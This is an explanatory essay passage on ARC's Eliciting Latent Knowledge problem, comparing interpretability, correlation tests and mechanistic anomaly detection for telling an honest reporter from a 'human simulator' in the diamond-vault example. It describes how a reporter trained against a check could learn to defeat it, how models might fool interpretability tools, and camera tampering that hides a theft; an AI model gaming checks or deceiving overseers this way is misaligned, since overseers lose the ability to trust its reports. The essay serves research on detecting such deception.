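Christiano and colleagues found a case in which a robber will steal a diamond unless a vault stops him. The diamond will look safe at the end if the vault succeeds or if something tampers with the camera to hide the theft. Some of the vault's action sequences have a property X, such as repeatedly accessing one location in the computer's memory. Repeated access can corrupt nearby memory and, eventually, the camera. The predictor models this mechanism, but people see only that X is present and don't know that it matters.

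Given X, the predictor puts the probability of tampering at 49%, and people put it at 1%. Both put the probability of a successful defence at 1%. We can treat tampering and defence as independent in each model. The probability that the diamond looks safe is then

predictor: 1 − (0.51 × 0.99) ≈ 49.5%

people: 1 − (0.99 × 0.99) ≈ 2.0%

The direct translator reports the predictor's own probabilities, so it gives tampering 49%, defence 1%, and both together 0.49 × 0.01 = 0.49%.

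The human simulator takes the footage from the predictor and the explanation from people. If the footage shows a theft, a person concludes that there was neither tampering nor a successful defence. If the diamond looks safe, Bayes' rule gives the person's beliefs:

P(tampering | looks safe, X) = 0.01 / 0.0199 ≈ 50%, and the same for defence

P(both | looks safe, X) = (0.01 × 0.01) / 0.0199 ≈ 0.5%

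The diamond looks safe 49.5% of the time, so the simulator's overall figures are about 25% for tampering, 25% for defence and 0.25% for both. ARC's report prints 0.5% for both, but that is the probability given that the diamond looks safe, and the overall figure is half as large. The full distributions, given X, are:

| What happened | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Tampering and a successful defence | 0.49% | 0.25% |
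| Tampering only | 48.51% | 24.63% |
| A successful defence only | 0.51% | 24.63% |
| Neither | 50.49% | 50.49% |

If the simulator's two events were independent, they would occur together in about 25% × 25%, or 6.2%, of cases. They actually occur together about 25 times less often. Their correlation is roughly −0.32, compared with zero for the translator.

The jump in successful defences from 1% to 25% might not alarm anybody. People can see that the diamond looks safe more often than they expected when X is present, and they may conclude that X helps the vault in some way they don't understand. The negative correlation is harder to explain. It arises because each safe-looking video has two possible explanations, and once the simulator has inferred one, it has less reason to infer the other.

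We can also work out when this will happen. Let *a* be the predictor's probability that the diamond looks safe, *h* the probability people give, and *t* and *d* people's probabilities for tampering and defence. For the simulator,

covariance = (*a* × *t* × *d* / *h*²) × (*h* − *a*)

This is negative when people underestimate how often the diamond will look safe, positive when they overestimate it, and zero when their estimate matches the predictor's. The simulator can therefore be detected only where the predictor has information about the footage that people lack.

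The analyst has to apply the test to all the cases with property X, not just those where the diamond looks safe. Among the safe-looking cases, even the direct translator shows a negative correlation, since at least one of tampering and defence must have occurred. The two may also not be independent, because the vault might have the resources for only one of them, and then an honest report would show a negative correlation too. Christiano and colleagues reply that the simulator's correlation would still be more negative than the translator's. This helps an analyst compare two candidate maps, but if she has only one, she can't tell from the sign alone which kind it is. She also has to notice X in the first place, which ARC says might take a lot of work.

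### Checks and training targets

ARC proposed this test as a penalty during training, but a reporter trained against it can learn to defeat it. The reporter starts with the simulator's answers and finds sets of properties, such as X, tampering and defence, where imitating people would produce a suspicious correlation. It then adjusts its answers to shift the correlation in the opposite direction, while keeping them compatible with the footage. It could then appear more consistent than the direct translator.

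To push in the right direction, it has to find where people's expectations are wrong. Running an enormous predictor many times would take a lot of computation, but Christiano and colleagues point out that a model only slightly better than the human one might reveal the same errors. If the human model has size *N*, the intermediate model might have size 2*N* and the predictor 10¹² × *N*. Running the intermediate model many times could still take much less computation than translating directly.

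The same correlation fails as a training target, but an analyst can use it after training to check a network that was never trained against it. The variables she examines formed while the predictor was learning to forecast footage, and nothing adjusted them to hide suspicious correlations. If she has mistaken a belief variable for the diamond variable, she should still find the negative correlation.

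Olah's programme includes using interpretability both to audit finished networks and to give feedback on a model's reasoning as part of the training objective. He compares this feedback to asking students to show their work. Hubinger quotes a warning, from a paper Olah co-wrote, that optimising a model to look right in an interpretability interface may lead to "the model fooling us". The case for reading the mechanism depends on keeping at least some checks out of training.

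Auditing puts some pressure on the model as well, because developers who discard a network that fails will train another. Suppose that half of all trained networks are bad, and that an audit catches nine in ten of the bad ones and passes all the good ones. If the developers keep retraining until a network passes, the probability that it is bad is

(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5) ≈ 9%

That is a large improvement on 50%, and no training step has taught any network to fool the audit. But if every network is bad, enough retries will eventually produce a bad one that passes. Retrying still selects for networks that pass, though much more weakly than gradient descent would. Critics raise a similar worry about the analyst, who may try many interpretations before settling on one, because they see this as a search too.

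Researchers can measure how good an audit is without relying on what people believe about the network. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* describes an auditing game in which one researcher secretly alters a network, perhaps so that it classifies pictures containing both a dog and a cat as rifles. Another researcher has to work out what changed using only interpretability tools, without looking at the network's errors. The first researcher knows what she changed, so she can check the answer.

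Hubinger's condition for auditing is that the AI must not be actively trying to deceive the tools. A network that only forecasts footage has no obvious reason to deceive them, but a more capable system that pursues its own goals might. It would then be less reassuring that nobody had trained the system against the audit.

### What has to be true of the network

All of this assumes that the relevant variables exist, that analysts can find them, and that people can name them.

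Olah expected them to exist because better networks seemed to him to have clearer concepts. He found InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, easier to interpret than AlexNet, a weaker one from 2012. His theory was that weak networks lack the capacity to express the concepts they need, so they rely on confused substitutes. This is a small amount of evidence from old image models, and it gives little reason to expect the same of a predictor with superhuman knowledge of a vault. Christiano and colleagues thought it possible that large language models mostly use human concepts and that researchers just have to find them, but also took seriously the possibility that some of the models' thinking is alien.

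Finding the variables is a separate problem. In a comment reviewing Hubinger's post *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Daniel Filan pointed out that neuroscientists struggle to recover human concepts from the brain's wiring and chemistry, even when people find those concepts easy to understand. He doubted that inspecting every weight and neuron by hand, as Olah's team had done, would scale. Methods have since moved beyond individual neurons, but in 2025 Sharkey and colleagues still judged that the field had "considerable distance to cover" on most of its goals, which include extracting latent knowledge. Later experiments test directly whether interpreters can recover knowledge deliberately hidden from them.

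Olah hoped that people could, with effort, still learn the alien concepts he expected in models beyond human level. He had already learned a lot about telling dog breeds apart by studying image classifiers. Hubinger was more optimistic, and suggested that interpretability might not decline at all if the human overseer had AI assistance.

ARC's narrow version of the problem makes the analyst's job easier because she only has to identify the variable, or combination of variables, that represents the diamond. She doesn't have to name everything in the network or understand the physics behind the tampering. In the simplest case, a single neuron represents the diamond, and she can find it by looking. But Christiano and colleagues note that fine-tuning a reporter with a penalty on complexity would also be relatively straightforward in that case. A trained reporter is least likely to go wrong on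 the networks that are easiest to read, so reading the mechanism offers little advantage unless it works on harder networks.

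## The view that the analyst's choices bring the failure back

If an analyst chooses an interpretation map because its answers look right to her, she may still end up with the human simulator. Christiano and colleagues raised this worry in a short appendix on mechanistic interpretability in their 2021 report.

### ARC's two questions

The appendix raises two questions, about how complex interpretations will have to become and how researchers (or the tools they build) decide which are correct. Neither is very hard when a single neuron represents the diamond and its connections distinguish it from a neuron for "human thinks there is a diamond".

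ARC worried about predictors in which a familiar concept is a very complicated function of the internals. In the worst case, specifying that function takes more information than specifying the predictor. A map from the internals to the concept that is this large can contain a lot of computation of its own. For example, it might read only the variables for the predicted footage and then calculate where a person would think the diamond is. The analyst would get sensible answers about the diamond's location and might believe she had found them in the predictor, when her map had computed them. Christiano and colleagues describe this as a reporter that can "make up" the structure researchers are looking for.

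To guard against this, researchers have to compare maps. ARC expects them to check whether their interpretations of different parts of the network are consistent, and to judge which map is less likely to contain made-up concepts. According to the appendix, these judgements amount to regularizers, like the penalties a builder adds to a reporter's training. If somebody could define them fully, they would be a plausible solution to ELK, and developers could use them as a loss function or as a recipe for automated interpretability. Without a full definition, we can't tell whether checks that work on one network will work on a more powerful one. This is why ARC considers interpretability and fine-tuning "extremely closely related" approaches to the problem.

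Sun and Toneva (2026) write in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* that researchers still have no precise definition of a valid interpretation and often produce interpretations ad hoc. Their method tests whether two models share an interpretation without describing that interpretation. This avoids some of the difficulty, but it wouldn't tell the vault's owner which variable represents her diamond.

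The appendix argues that analysts have to solve the same selection problem, not that they will choose badly. It treats the difference in method between ARC and interpretability researchers as more important than the difference between reading a network and training a reporter. ARC held to its worst-case standard, whereas interpretability researchers mostly study how current networks organise knowledge and hope to extend what they learn as models improve.

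### When training and analysis select the same map

We can write the two selection procedures in the same terms. Suppose there are *n* cases that people think they understand. Let *E*(*m*) be the number of these in which map *m* gives an answer that people reject, and let *R*(*m*) measure how complicated or contrived the map is. Training a reporter with a regularizer of strength λ selects the map that minimises

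*E*(*m*) + λ*R*(*m*)

Now suppose that an analyst gives each map a point for every answer that looks right to her and subtracts points for contrivance. She selects the map that maximises

*n* − *E*(*m*) − λ*R*(*m*)

Her score is *n* minus the training loss, so the two procedures rank every map in the same order. They would still select the same map if they shared only their set of candidates and their top choice. If the human simulator gives at least as many expected answers as the direct translator and seems less contrived, both procedures rank it above the translator.

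The analyst can escape this result by using evidence that doesn't come from people's answers. Let *V*(*m*) measure how well a map predicts the results of causal interventions, and let μ be the weight she gives it. Her score becomes

*n* − *E*(*m*) − λ*R*(*m*) + μ*V*(*m*)

and she prefers the translator *T* to the simulator *H* when

μ[*V*(*T*) − *V*(*H*)] > λ[*R*(*T*) − *R*(*H*)] + [*E*(*T*) − *E*(*H*)]

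The right-hand side is the translator's handicap. Suppose that people are wrong about two of the cases and the translator's map is three units more contrived than the simulator's, with both weights equal to one. The interventions then have to favour the translator by more than five units for the analyst to select it. If she performs no interventions, or only ones that both maps predict equally well, she selects the simulator.

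Defenders of interpretability can reply that *V* is the reason for examining the network's internals. Experiments like the one with the ripped screen do require general knowledge about diamonds, but that knowledge is much safer to rely on than the analyst's opinion about whether this particular diamond is in the vault.

ARC would presumably respond that developers could also include *V* in a reporter's training loss, so *V* doesn't distinguish the two approaches. That is right about the formula, but an analyst can still hold her interventions back from training, as with ARC's correlation test. She loses some of that advantage if she searches through a great many maps for one that passes.

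### How many wrong maps survive

Here is an illustration of how such a search can go wrong. Suppose there are *N* wrong maps and *k* independent checks, and that a wrong map passes each check with probability *p*. The average number of wrong maps that pass every check is

*N* × *p*^*k*

If there are a million wrong maps and each has a 0.1 probability of passing each of six checks, we expect one wrong map to pass all six. The chance that at least one does is about 63%. If the right map also passes and the analyst picks at random among the maps that pass, she picks the right one only about 63% of the time.

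She can improve these odds with just two more checks, which reduce the average number of wrong maps that survive to 0.01. But *N* counts every map that she or her software could have chosen, and it may be enormous. If a map assigns one of 10,000 variables to each of 20 concepts, there are 10^80 possible maps, and the analyst needs 80 checks to bring the average down to one.

Lenient checks are a bigger problem. If a wrong map passes each check with probability 0.9, more than half of the original million remain after six checks, and the analyst would need about 131 checks to get down to one.

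Nobody has measured *p* for maps of a predictor like the vault's, but some standard checks in interpretability seem lenient. Researchers often look for features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rebuild a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) fixed parts of some autoencoders at or near random values and trained the remaining parts on activations from small language models. These autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. On a test of whether researchers could use the features to make targeted changes to the model, they scored 0.73, compared with 0.72 for the fully trained ones.

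These results show that a high score is weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the network's own features. They don't show that any autoencoder would score well, because the partly random ones had still learned something. Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations out of 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Three of the four autoencoder designs recovered only 7–9% of the features, even though their reconstructions accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations. The fourth recovered 43%. The experimenters could detect these failures only because they already knew the features.

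The human simulator still passes every check that only compares answers with people's correct judgements, so with checks of that kind the average number of wrong survivors is

*N* × *p*^*k* + 1

Interventions and ARC's correlation test can rule out the simulator. If the simulator had a 50% chance of passing each such check, and the checks were independent, its chance of passing seven would be less than 1%.

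### A circuit with two causes

A small circuit shows what the analyst can learn from structure and where she has to bring in knowledge of her own. Suppose that a predictor contains two variables, *x* and *y*, each of which can be on or off, and that

footage shows a diamond = *x* OR *y*

Variable *x* is on when the diamond is on its pedestal, and *y* is on when somebody has altered the camera to show one. The analyst doesn't know this yet. She can discover by experiment that when both variables are off, turning on either one makes a diamond appear in the footage, and that when both are on, turning off just one changes nothing. This tells her that the footage has two separate causes, each sufficient without the other. It doesn't tell her which of them is the diamond, because *x* OR *y* is the same function as *y* OR *x*. (Philosophers and mathematicians have studied how far this sort of relabelling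 can go in larger systems.)

Even finding both causes takes some care. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) also analyzes an OR gate. Activation patching copies an internal value from one run of a network into another. If the analyst starts with a run in which both variables are on and copies in an "off" value for either one alone, the output stays the same, so she may conclude that neither variable matters. If she starts with both off, copying in an "on" value for either one changes the output, so she finds both. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), three methods for finding circuits all failed to identify both inputs to an OR gate in a toy network.

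*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) explains one reason for such failures. Circuit-finding methods usually look for the smallest part of the network that reproduces its output. Either input to an OR gate can produce the gate's output without the other, so the smallest circuit leaves one of them out. In the vault, an analyst could find a circuit that includes the diamond but omits the camera tampering. The search that produced this misleading circuit would have minimised an error plus a penalty on size, without using any human answers. Chen and colleagues recover both inputs by combining the two kinds of patching, which adds little computation. This is a technical remedy for missing a cause, but the analyst still has to name the causes she finds.

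She names *x* and *y* by looking at what else they affect. An altered camera should also change how the rest of the room looks, perhaps by hiding a guard who walks past. A missing diamond should still be missing after somebody repairs the camera. She can also stage a theft in plain view and check that *x* turns off while *y* stays off. These tests rely on what she already knows about diamonds and cameras, but that knowledge is ordinary enough for her to be confident in the names.

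Now add a third cause, *z*, an optical effect that sends an image of a diamond to the lens when the pedestal is empty. It never occurs in any case that people understand. Suppose that the predictor first combines *z* with the diamond variable:

*w* = *x* OR *z*

footage shows a diamond = *w* OR *y*

An analyst who works backwards from the footage comes to *w* before she comes to *x*. Here is what happens if she gives either variable the label "the diamond is present":

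| Situation | *x* | *y* | *z* | Footage | Answer if *x* means "diamond" | Answer if *w* means "diamond" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing happens | on | off | off | diamond | present | present |
| Theft in plain view | off | off | off | no diamond | gone | gone |
| Theft with an altered camera that people spot | off | on | off | diamond | gone | gone |
| Theft with the optical effect | off | off | on | diamond | gone | present |

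People understand the first three situations, and both labels give the right answer in all of them. The two maps are equally simple, since each reads a single variable. In the fourth situation, *w* gives the answer of a person who knows about altered cameras but not about the optical effect. An analyst who labels *w* as the diamond therefore gets a human simulator without training anything.

She can avoid this mistake if she keeps examining the network. The connection from *z* to *w* is there even though *z* has always been off. She can turn *z* on by hand and see a diamond appear in the footage while *x* is still off. She may not know what *z* is, because no case she understands ever turns it on, but she doesn't need to. Once she sees that *w* has an input besides *x*, she has a reason not to call *w* the diamond. Scoring a trained reporter only on the first three situations provides no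 such reason.

This is easy with five variables. In a large network, each variable may have thousands of inputs, most of them weak, and the analyst has to decide which ones to investigate.

### Where the choices enter

In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) measured how much an analyst's choices can affect the result. He used automated circuit discovery to explain how GPT-2 small, an early language model, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". He varied seven choices, including the prompts, the data used to corrupt them and the measure of success, taking every setting from a published implementation. He then used a fixed rule to turn each circuit into a short claim about its size and which layers contributed most.

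Of the 15,840 combinations of settings that ran, 7,561 produced a claim. Two combinations chosen at random gave different claims 73.2% of the time. The most common claim attributed the behaviour mainly to early layers, and the next most common attributed it to late layers.

Much of this disagreement came from differences in circuit size. When Mahale looked only at which layers equal-sized circuits were in, 27.1% of pairs disagreed, compared with 38.2% for random circuits. The method therefore did better than chance, but not well enough for two competent analysts to rely on getting the same answer. The study covers one small model and one task, and Mahale makes no claim about larger models.

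These results show that the analyst's choices matter, but not that they favour what people already believe, as the critics' argument requires. That bias appears if an analyst sees several circuits and keeps the one she expected. Mahale suggests that analysts state in advance which settings are defensible and how they will turn a circuit into a claim, then report how many of the settings lead to the same claim. This makes it harder to pick a favourite, but all of the settings could still lead to the same mistake. For example, none would reveal the optical effect if an analyst tried them only on the first three situations in the table.

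The *dataset* is therefore one of the choices that matters most. An analyst doesn't need human labels for the inputs she studies, so she can run the predictor on plans that nobody understands and look for variables that become active only on those plans. But she can't try every plan. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023), which studies a small network that combines permutations, lists access to every possible input as one of the advantages that researchers lack with real-world models.

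She also has to choose a *unit of analysis*, such as neurons, directions in activation space or circuits. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) points out that even "unsupervised" methods assume something about which components to study. If the network stores information in directions spread across many neurons, examining neurons one at a time won't reveal much. Researchers who use autoencoders still face this choice. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025), different autoencoder settings divide the same activations into coarser or finer features, and researchers have no principled basis for preferring one division.

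Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, reply that researchers should treat their choice of unit as a hypothesis and test it. Someone who finds a neuron for the diamond should check whether the other neurons still carry the information without it. Someone who finds a pattern across many neurons should check whether a few of them are enough to produce the effect. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* goes further, giving up the search for a single correct way to divide the network and recommending that each division be judged by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. This may be enough for the vault if two acceptable divisions agree about whether the diamond is there, but the owner still has to choose between them if they disagree.

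Human beliefs can enter most directly through the labels, which are written descriptions of features. A common way to test a label is to measure how well it predicts when the feature is active. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that features from networks with random parameters can score surprisingly close to features from trained ones. A label can therefore fit a feature well even when the network has learned nothing.

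Interventions are a better test, but they can mislead too. Hu and colleagues give an example from neuroscience: briefly silencing one brain region in a zebra finch disrupts its song immediately, yet a bird with permanent damage to the same region recovers. The sudden change had disturbed other regions that depend on it. They therefore want researchers to say exactly what a component does and to predict which later quantities should change, how they should change, and which should stay the same. A variable for the diamond and a variable for someone's belief about it would have to pass different tests. Even then, Hu and colleagues think that showing a mechanism in the model matches the world requires evidence from outside the model. The vault's owner could sometimes get such evidence by walking in and looking at the pedestal.

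Finally, the analyst has to choose a *stopping point*. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that an analysis often finds one real cause of a behaviour without finding the others, which makes it hard to tell whether it is sufficient. This can happen even in tiny networks. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) describes two earlier teams that studied the same kind of network on the same task. One concluded that the network represents permutations as matrices and multiplies them, and the other that it sorts them into sets called cosets. Wu and colleagues found structure that both teams had overlooked and used it to bring the two accounts closer together.

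The best reply is to measure how much of the network's behaviour an explanation leaves out. Wu and colleagues did this by asking how good a guarantee of the network's accuracy each explanation could support, and they couldn't get a useful one from either earlier account alone. The analyst still has to decide how large a gap to accept, and an average can hide an important error. If the optical effect appears in one of every million plans she tests, an explanation that ignores it will be wrong about only that one. But the vault's search procedure looks for plans whose footage shows a diamond, so it may find that plan and carry it out.

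## The view that explanations can be judged without an analyst

It might be enough for the vault's owner to know whether a new plan keeps a diamond on camera for the same reason that honest plans do, without knowing what every variable in the predictor means. ARC has spent several years trying to turn this idea into a formal test. An algorithm would find the reason and check whether it applies, so the result wouldn't depend on which interpretation looked right to an analyst. Nobody has built such a test yet, but ARC has worked out a good deal of what it would have to do.

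### Why the footage looks consistent

In their 2021 report, Christiano and colleagues imagine that somebody secretly swaps a chair for an identical-looking one at 7:05pm. Normally a chair looks the same from one minute to the next because nothing has happened to it, but at 7:06 this chair looks the same only because someone matched the replacement to the original. They only need to find out that the usual explanation is false. The AI doesn't have to describe the swap, which may involve technology that people have never heard of.

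The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) favourite approach to ELK at the time was to ask why a reporter's answers are consistent. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, which describes ARC's work during 2022, applies the same question to the predictor's footage. Footage of a safe diamond follows a very specific pattern. Millions of pixels form the image, several cameras show it from matching angles, and the diamond keeps its shape and position from frame to frame. One explanation is that the predictor learned from real footage, and real diamonds behave this way. ARC instead wants an explanation that starts from the network's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and its inputs, and shows how the computation produces the pattern. This explanation needn't mention training, because the weights determine what the network does.

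### Comparing a new case with trusted ones

Mechanistic anomaly detection flags an input when a familiar output has an unfamiliar internal cause. It starts with trusted cases, where the owner is confident that the camera shows a diamond only when a diamond is there. An algorithm then looks for an explanation of why the predictor so often predicts a diamond in these cases. When the vault's AI proposes a new plan and the predictor again predicts a diamond, the algorithm checks whether the same explanation covers this prediction.

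For a predictor that models physics, the explanation might be that the camera picks up light reflecting from a stable arrangement of atoms. If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the image stays the same but the arrangement changes, so the explanation no longer applies. The explanation fails even if the fake matches the diamond atom for atom, because atoms normally stay in place when small disturbances can't dislodge them, and here a huge disturbance happened to leave the same arrangement.

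To put this in numbers, let *f*(*x*) be 1 if the predictor expects the camera to show a diamond on input *x*, and 0 if it doesn't. If the diamond stays put in 90% of the trusted cases and visibly disappears in the rest, the average E[*f*] is 0.9. On a new input *x*′ where the predictor expects a diamond, the deviation from the average is

*f*(*x*′) − E[*f*] = 1 − 0.9 = +0.1

The Alignment Research Center wants to know how much of this deviation comes from the mechanisms that made *f* vary in the trusted cases. Here is a very simple predictor for which we can work it out:

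*f* = *d* + *t*

The variable *d* is 1 when the diamond is undisturbed, and *t* is 1 when the diamond is gone but tampering makes the camera show one. In the trusted cases *t* is always 0, so all the variation in *f* comes from *d*.

| New plan | Total deviation | Part due to *d* | Part due to anything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays | +0.1 | 1 − 0.9 = +0.1 | 0 |
| Theft with tampering | +0.1 | 0 − 0.9 = −0.9 | +1.0 |

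The footage shows a diamond in both rows, and the total deviation is the same. In the second row, the normal mechanism alone would have removed the diamond from the footage, but something that never operated in the trusted cases put it back.

This calculation doesn't require a name for *d*. The algorithm identifies *d* by its effect on *f* in the trusted cases, so *d* could be a single neuron or a complicated function of a billion variables. People only have to look at the footage and judge whether it shows a diamond. Because nobody has to translate the predictor's concepts into human ones, ontology mismatch is much less of a problem than it is for an interpretation map. *A gentle introduction to mechanistic anomaly detection* (Jenner, 2024) describes the method as similar to mechanistic interpretability, except that it "doesn't demand human understanding".

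The owner also learns less from it. She finds out that the usual mechanism didn't produce the camera's image of the diamond, but not where the diamond went or who took it. That may be enough for her to choose between plans.

*MAD Agenda*, a research proposal on mechanistic anomaly detection, warns against confusing the method with the detection of unusual inputs. A plan may use the vault's actuators in a combination nobody has tried and still protect the diamond in the normal way. Another plan may look routine but work by tampering. The method has to flag the second plan and pass the first, so it has to examine how the predictor handles each input.

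### Several reasons for the same footage

A real predictor will probably contain many mechanisms that can put a diamond in the footage, and the owner won't know which of them are bad. She may still be confident that the bad ones are rare in her trusted cases. ARC's proposal has her pick a small number ε that is larger than the share of the effect that bad mechanisms could account for. If the mechanisms operate separately and mechanism *k* produces the effect with probability *p*ₖ, then a set of mechanisms is "plausibly good" when

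sum of *p*ₖ over the set ≥ (1 − ε) × sum of *p*ₖ over all mechanisms

The owner rejects a plan if any plausibly good set fails to account for the diamond in its predicted footage.

For example, four mechanisms might account for 70%, 29%, 0.9% and 0.1% of the trusted cases where a diamond appears. If ε is 0.5%, a plausibly good set can leave out the rarest mechanism but must include the other three, so the test flags only diamonds that the rarest one produces. If ε is 1%, a set can also leave out the 0.9% mechanism, and the owner gets false alarms if that mechanism is a harmless but uncommon way for a diamond to stay in view. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) describes an extreme case where a billion equally common mechanisms keep the diamond in view and ε is one in a billion, so the test can't distinguish any one of them from tampering. ARC considers these false alarms manageable because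 the owner can make ε smaller, or ask the AI for plans whose reasons for success occur in roughly the normal proportions.

Each set has to be made up of mechanisms, like the terms in a sum. If the algorithm could pick individual cases instead, it could always find a set that covered nearly all the trusted cases and excluded the new one, so it would flag every new case.

New and clever defences cause a more serious kind of false alarm. If nobody tries to steal the diamond in the trusted cases, it appears on camera because no one disturbed it. When a robber turns up and the vault stops him in a clever way, the diamond is on camera for a different reason, so the test may flag the defence as readily as it flags tampering.

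ARC's suggested repair uses a second sensor, a pressure plate under the diamond. In 90% of the trusted cases both sensors report a diamond, and in the rest neither does. If they were independent, both would report one in only 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of cases. The excess agreement is

0.90 − 0.81 = 0.09 = 0.9 × (1 − 0.9)

The last expression is the variance of "the diamond is safe", since that fact drives both sensors. Any good explanation of the agreement must therefore include the diamond's safety. A clever defence makes the diamond safe, and its safety then affects both sensors in the usual way. A robber who tampers with both sensors is also a common cause of their readings, but he affects them without making the diamond safe. Because tampering explains almost none of the agreement in the trusted cases, an explanation that omits it can plausibly still be good. The test should then pass the defence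 and flag the tampering. ARC set this idea aside until it had a better account of explanation, since the details depend on one.

### What would count as an explanation

An algorithm can't look for explanations until somebody defines them. In his talk *Formalizing Explanations of Neural Network Behaviors*, Christiano (2023) says that interpretability researchers usually aim for an informal understanding of how a model works, which makes their results hard to evaluate. Formal proofs about large networks seem far out of reach, so he wants a notion of explanation that is much weaker than proof but still precise. *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained* describes ARC's approach as focusing on what people want to use explanations for, rather than on the explanations themselves.

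ARC's main candidate is the *heuristic argument*. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, start with a default that people already use when they know nothing about how two quantities are related:

E[*XY*] = E[*X*] E[*Y*]

The 81% in the sensor example came from this default. Further arguments can improve such an estimate, as an example with prime numbers shows. A number *n* near one million is prime with a probability of about 1/ln(1,000,000), or 7.2%. If the primality of *n* and of *n* + 2 were independent, both would be prime about 0.52% of the time. But if *n* is odd then so is *n* + 2, which doubles the estimate to 1.05%. Allowing for divisibility by three reduces it to 0.79%, and allowing for larger divisors brings it down towards 0.69%. Each step is a definite argument that anyone can check, although none proves anything about how many such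 pairs exist, and the estimate remains open to revision.

ARC hopes to treat a neural network the same way. The default assumptions give a poor estimate of how often the footage shows a diamond, because independent pixels would almost never form one. An explanation corrects the estimate by describing structure that the default assumptions leave out.

The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one researcher's more recent account of the programme, adds the rule that an explanation may never assume that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. His example is estimating whether numbers below 2³⁰ more often have an even or an odd number of prime factors. Each number scores +1 if its count of prime factors is even and −1 if it is odd. If a check of 1,000 numbers finds 520 even counts and 480 odd ones, ordinary sampling gives an average score of 40/1,000, or 0.04,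 for all the numbers. The mechanistic estimate keeps a score of zero for every unchecked number, so it gives 40/2³⁰, or about 0.00000004.

This rule stops an explanation from ending too early. In the circuit with the optical effect, an explanation would have to use the weights and the inputs to derive how often the variable combining the effect with the diamond is on, rather than just record that it usually is. In the trusted cases, that derivation leads back to the diamond.

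The Alignment Research Center also suggested that *causal scrubbing*, a method from Redwood Research, might serve the same purpose. A researcher states which internal variables matter for a behaviour and how. She then replaces the activations she considers irrelevant with activations from other inputs, and measures how much of the behaviour survives. The resulting score doesn't depend on how convincing she finds the hypothesis, but it does depend on the inputs. If tampering never occurs in the trusted cases, swapping the tampering variable from one trusted case into another changes nothing, so a hypothesis that leaves out tampering can still get a perfect score. This is fine for anomaly detection, which needs an explanation of the trusted cases only, but it would mislead someone who wanted a complete account of the network.

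*Compact proofs* are stricter. Anyone can prove how accurate a small network is by running it on every input, without understanding it. An explanation is useful if it lets us prove a minimum accuracy with much less computation. For a network that adds two numbers modulo 1,000, the exhaustive proof takes a million runs. If an explanation lets us prove that the output depends only on the sum, we need just one run for each of the 1,000 possible sums, plus the computation for that proof. A false explanation can't support a false guarantee, because the proof would fail. Wu and colleagues compared rival explanations of small networks in this way. But a guarantee about average accuracy doesn't explain why a network gave its answer on a particular input, which is what the vault's owner wants to know.

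A fourth candidate is *compression*. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, connect understanding with the ability to describe observations more briefly by using their regularities. They say compression alone isn't enough, since a zip file is shorter than the original but isn't necessarily easier to understand. They also require an explanation's intermediate steps to match the network's activations layer by layer, which is stricter than requiring the same outputs. This would rule out an interpretation map that computes a person's beliefs by itself and attributes them to the network. Unlike ARC's approach, their account also includes a conjecture that people can understand the algorithms in networks that generalise well.

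In a recent account, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) says compression is also its best guess about how to describe a network's structure. The standard measure of compressibility, Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest program that produces a given string. A random string scores very high, even though its randomness is the only important thing about it. ARC is therefore interested in *sophistication*, which roughly counts only the part of the description that captures structure. Running time matters too. A short program could in principle reproduce AlphaZero, a network that learned board games without a training set, by encoding the rules, the learning algorithm and a random seed. But running it would repeat the whole training process, so ARC is considering a series of longer programs that run faster. ARC calls many of these thoughts "half-baked" and says it doesn't yet fully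 understand a single non-trivial example.

### Finding the explanation

Even with a perfect definition of an explanation, finding explanations would be hard for the algorithm. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* identifies this as the plan's main technical risk. It also argues that the goal is modest by the standards of interpretability, because an explanation can be far too large for anyone to read. An explanation of a network with 175 billion parameters might itself have 175 billion parameters. If explanations were never larger than the networks they explain, an algorithm could perhaps search for both at the same time, updating the explanation whenever training updates the network.

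An explanation can be larger than the predictor it explains. The rules of the Game of Life take perhaps 200 bits to write down, but a regularity in the cell counts might depend on a pattern of 250 cells. ARC replies that such a pattern affects the predictions only if it appears fairly often while the predictor simulates random cells, so a search that uses about as much computation as the simulation should also find it. This is plausible for gliders, but the general claim is still an unproven conjecture.

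Cryptography gives another reason for concern. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can efficiently learn anything from its code beyond what it does. If training produced weights like that, examining the finished network would be hopeless in the worst case. The Alignment Research Center proposes watching the network during training and recording each piece of structure as it forms. Interpretability researchers often have only the finished network, so they couldn't do this.

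### Mechanisms that nobody can tell apart

Finding an explanation may not be enough either. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* considers the possibility that two different mechanisms can produce the same output and no efficient algorithm can determine which one produced it.

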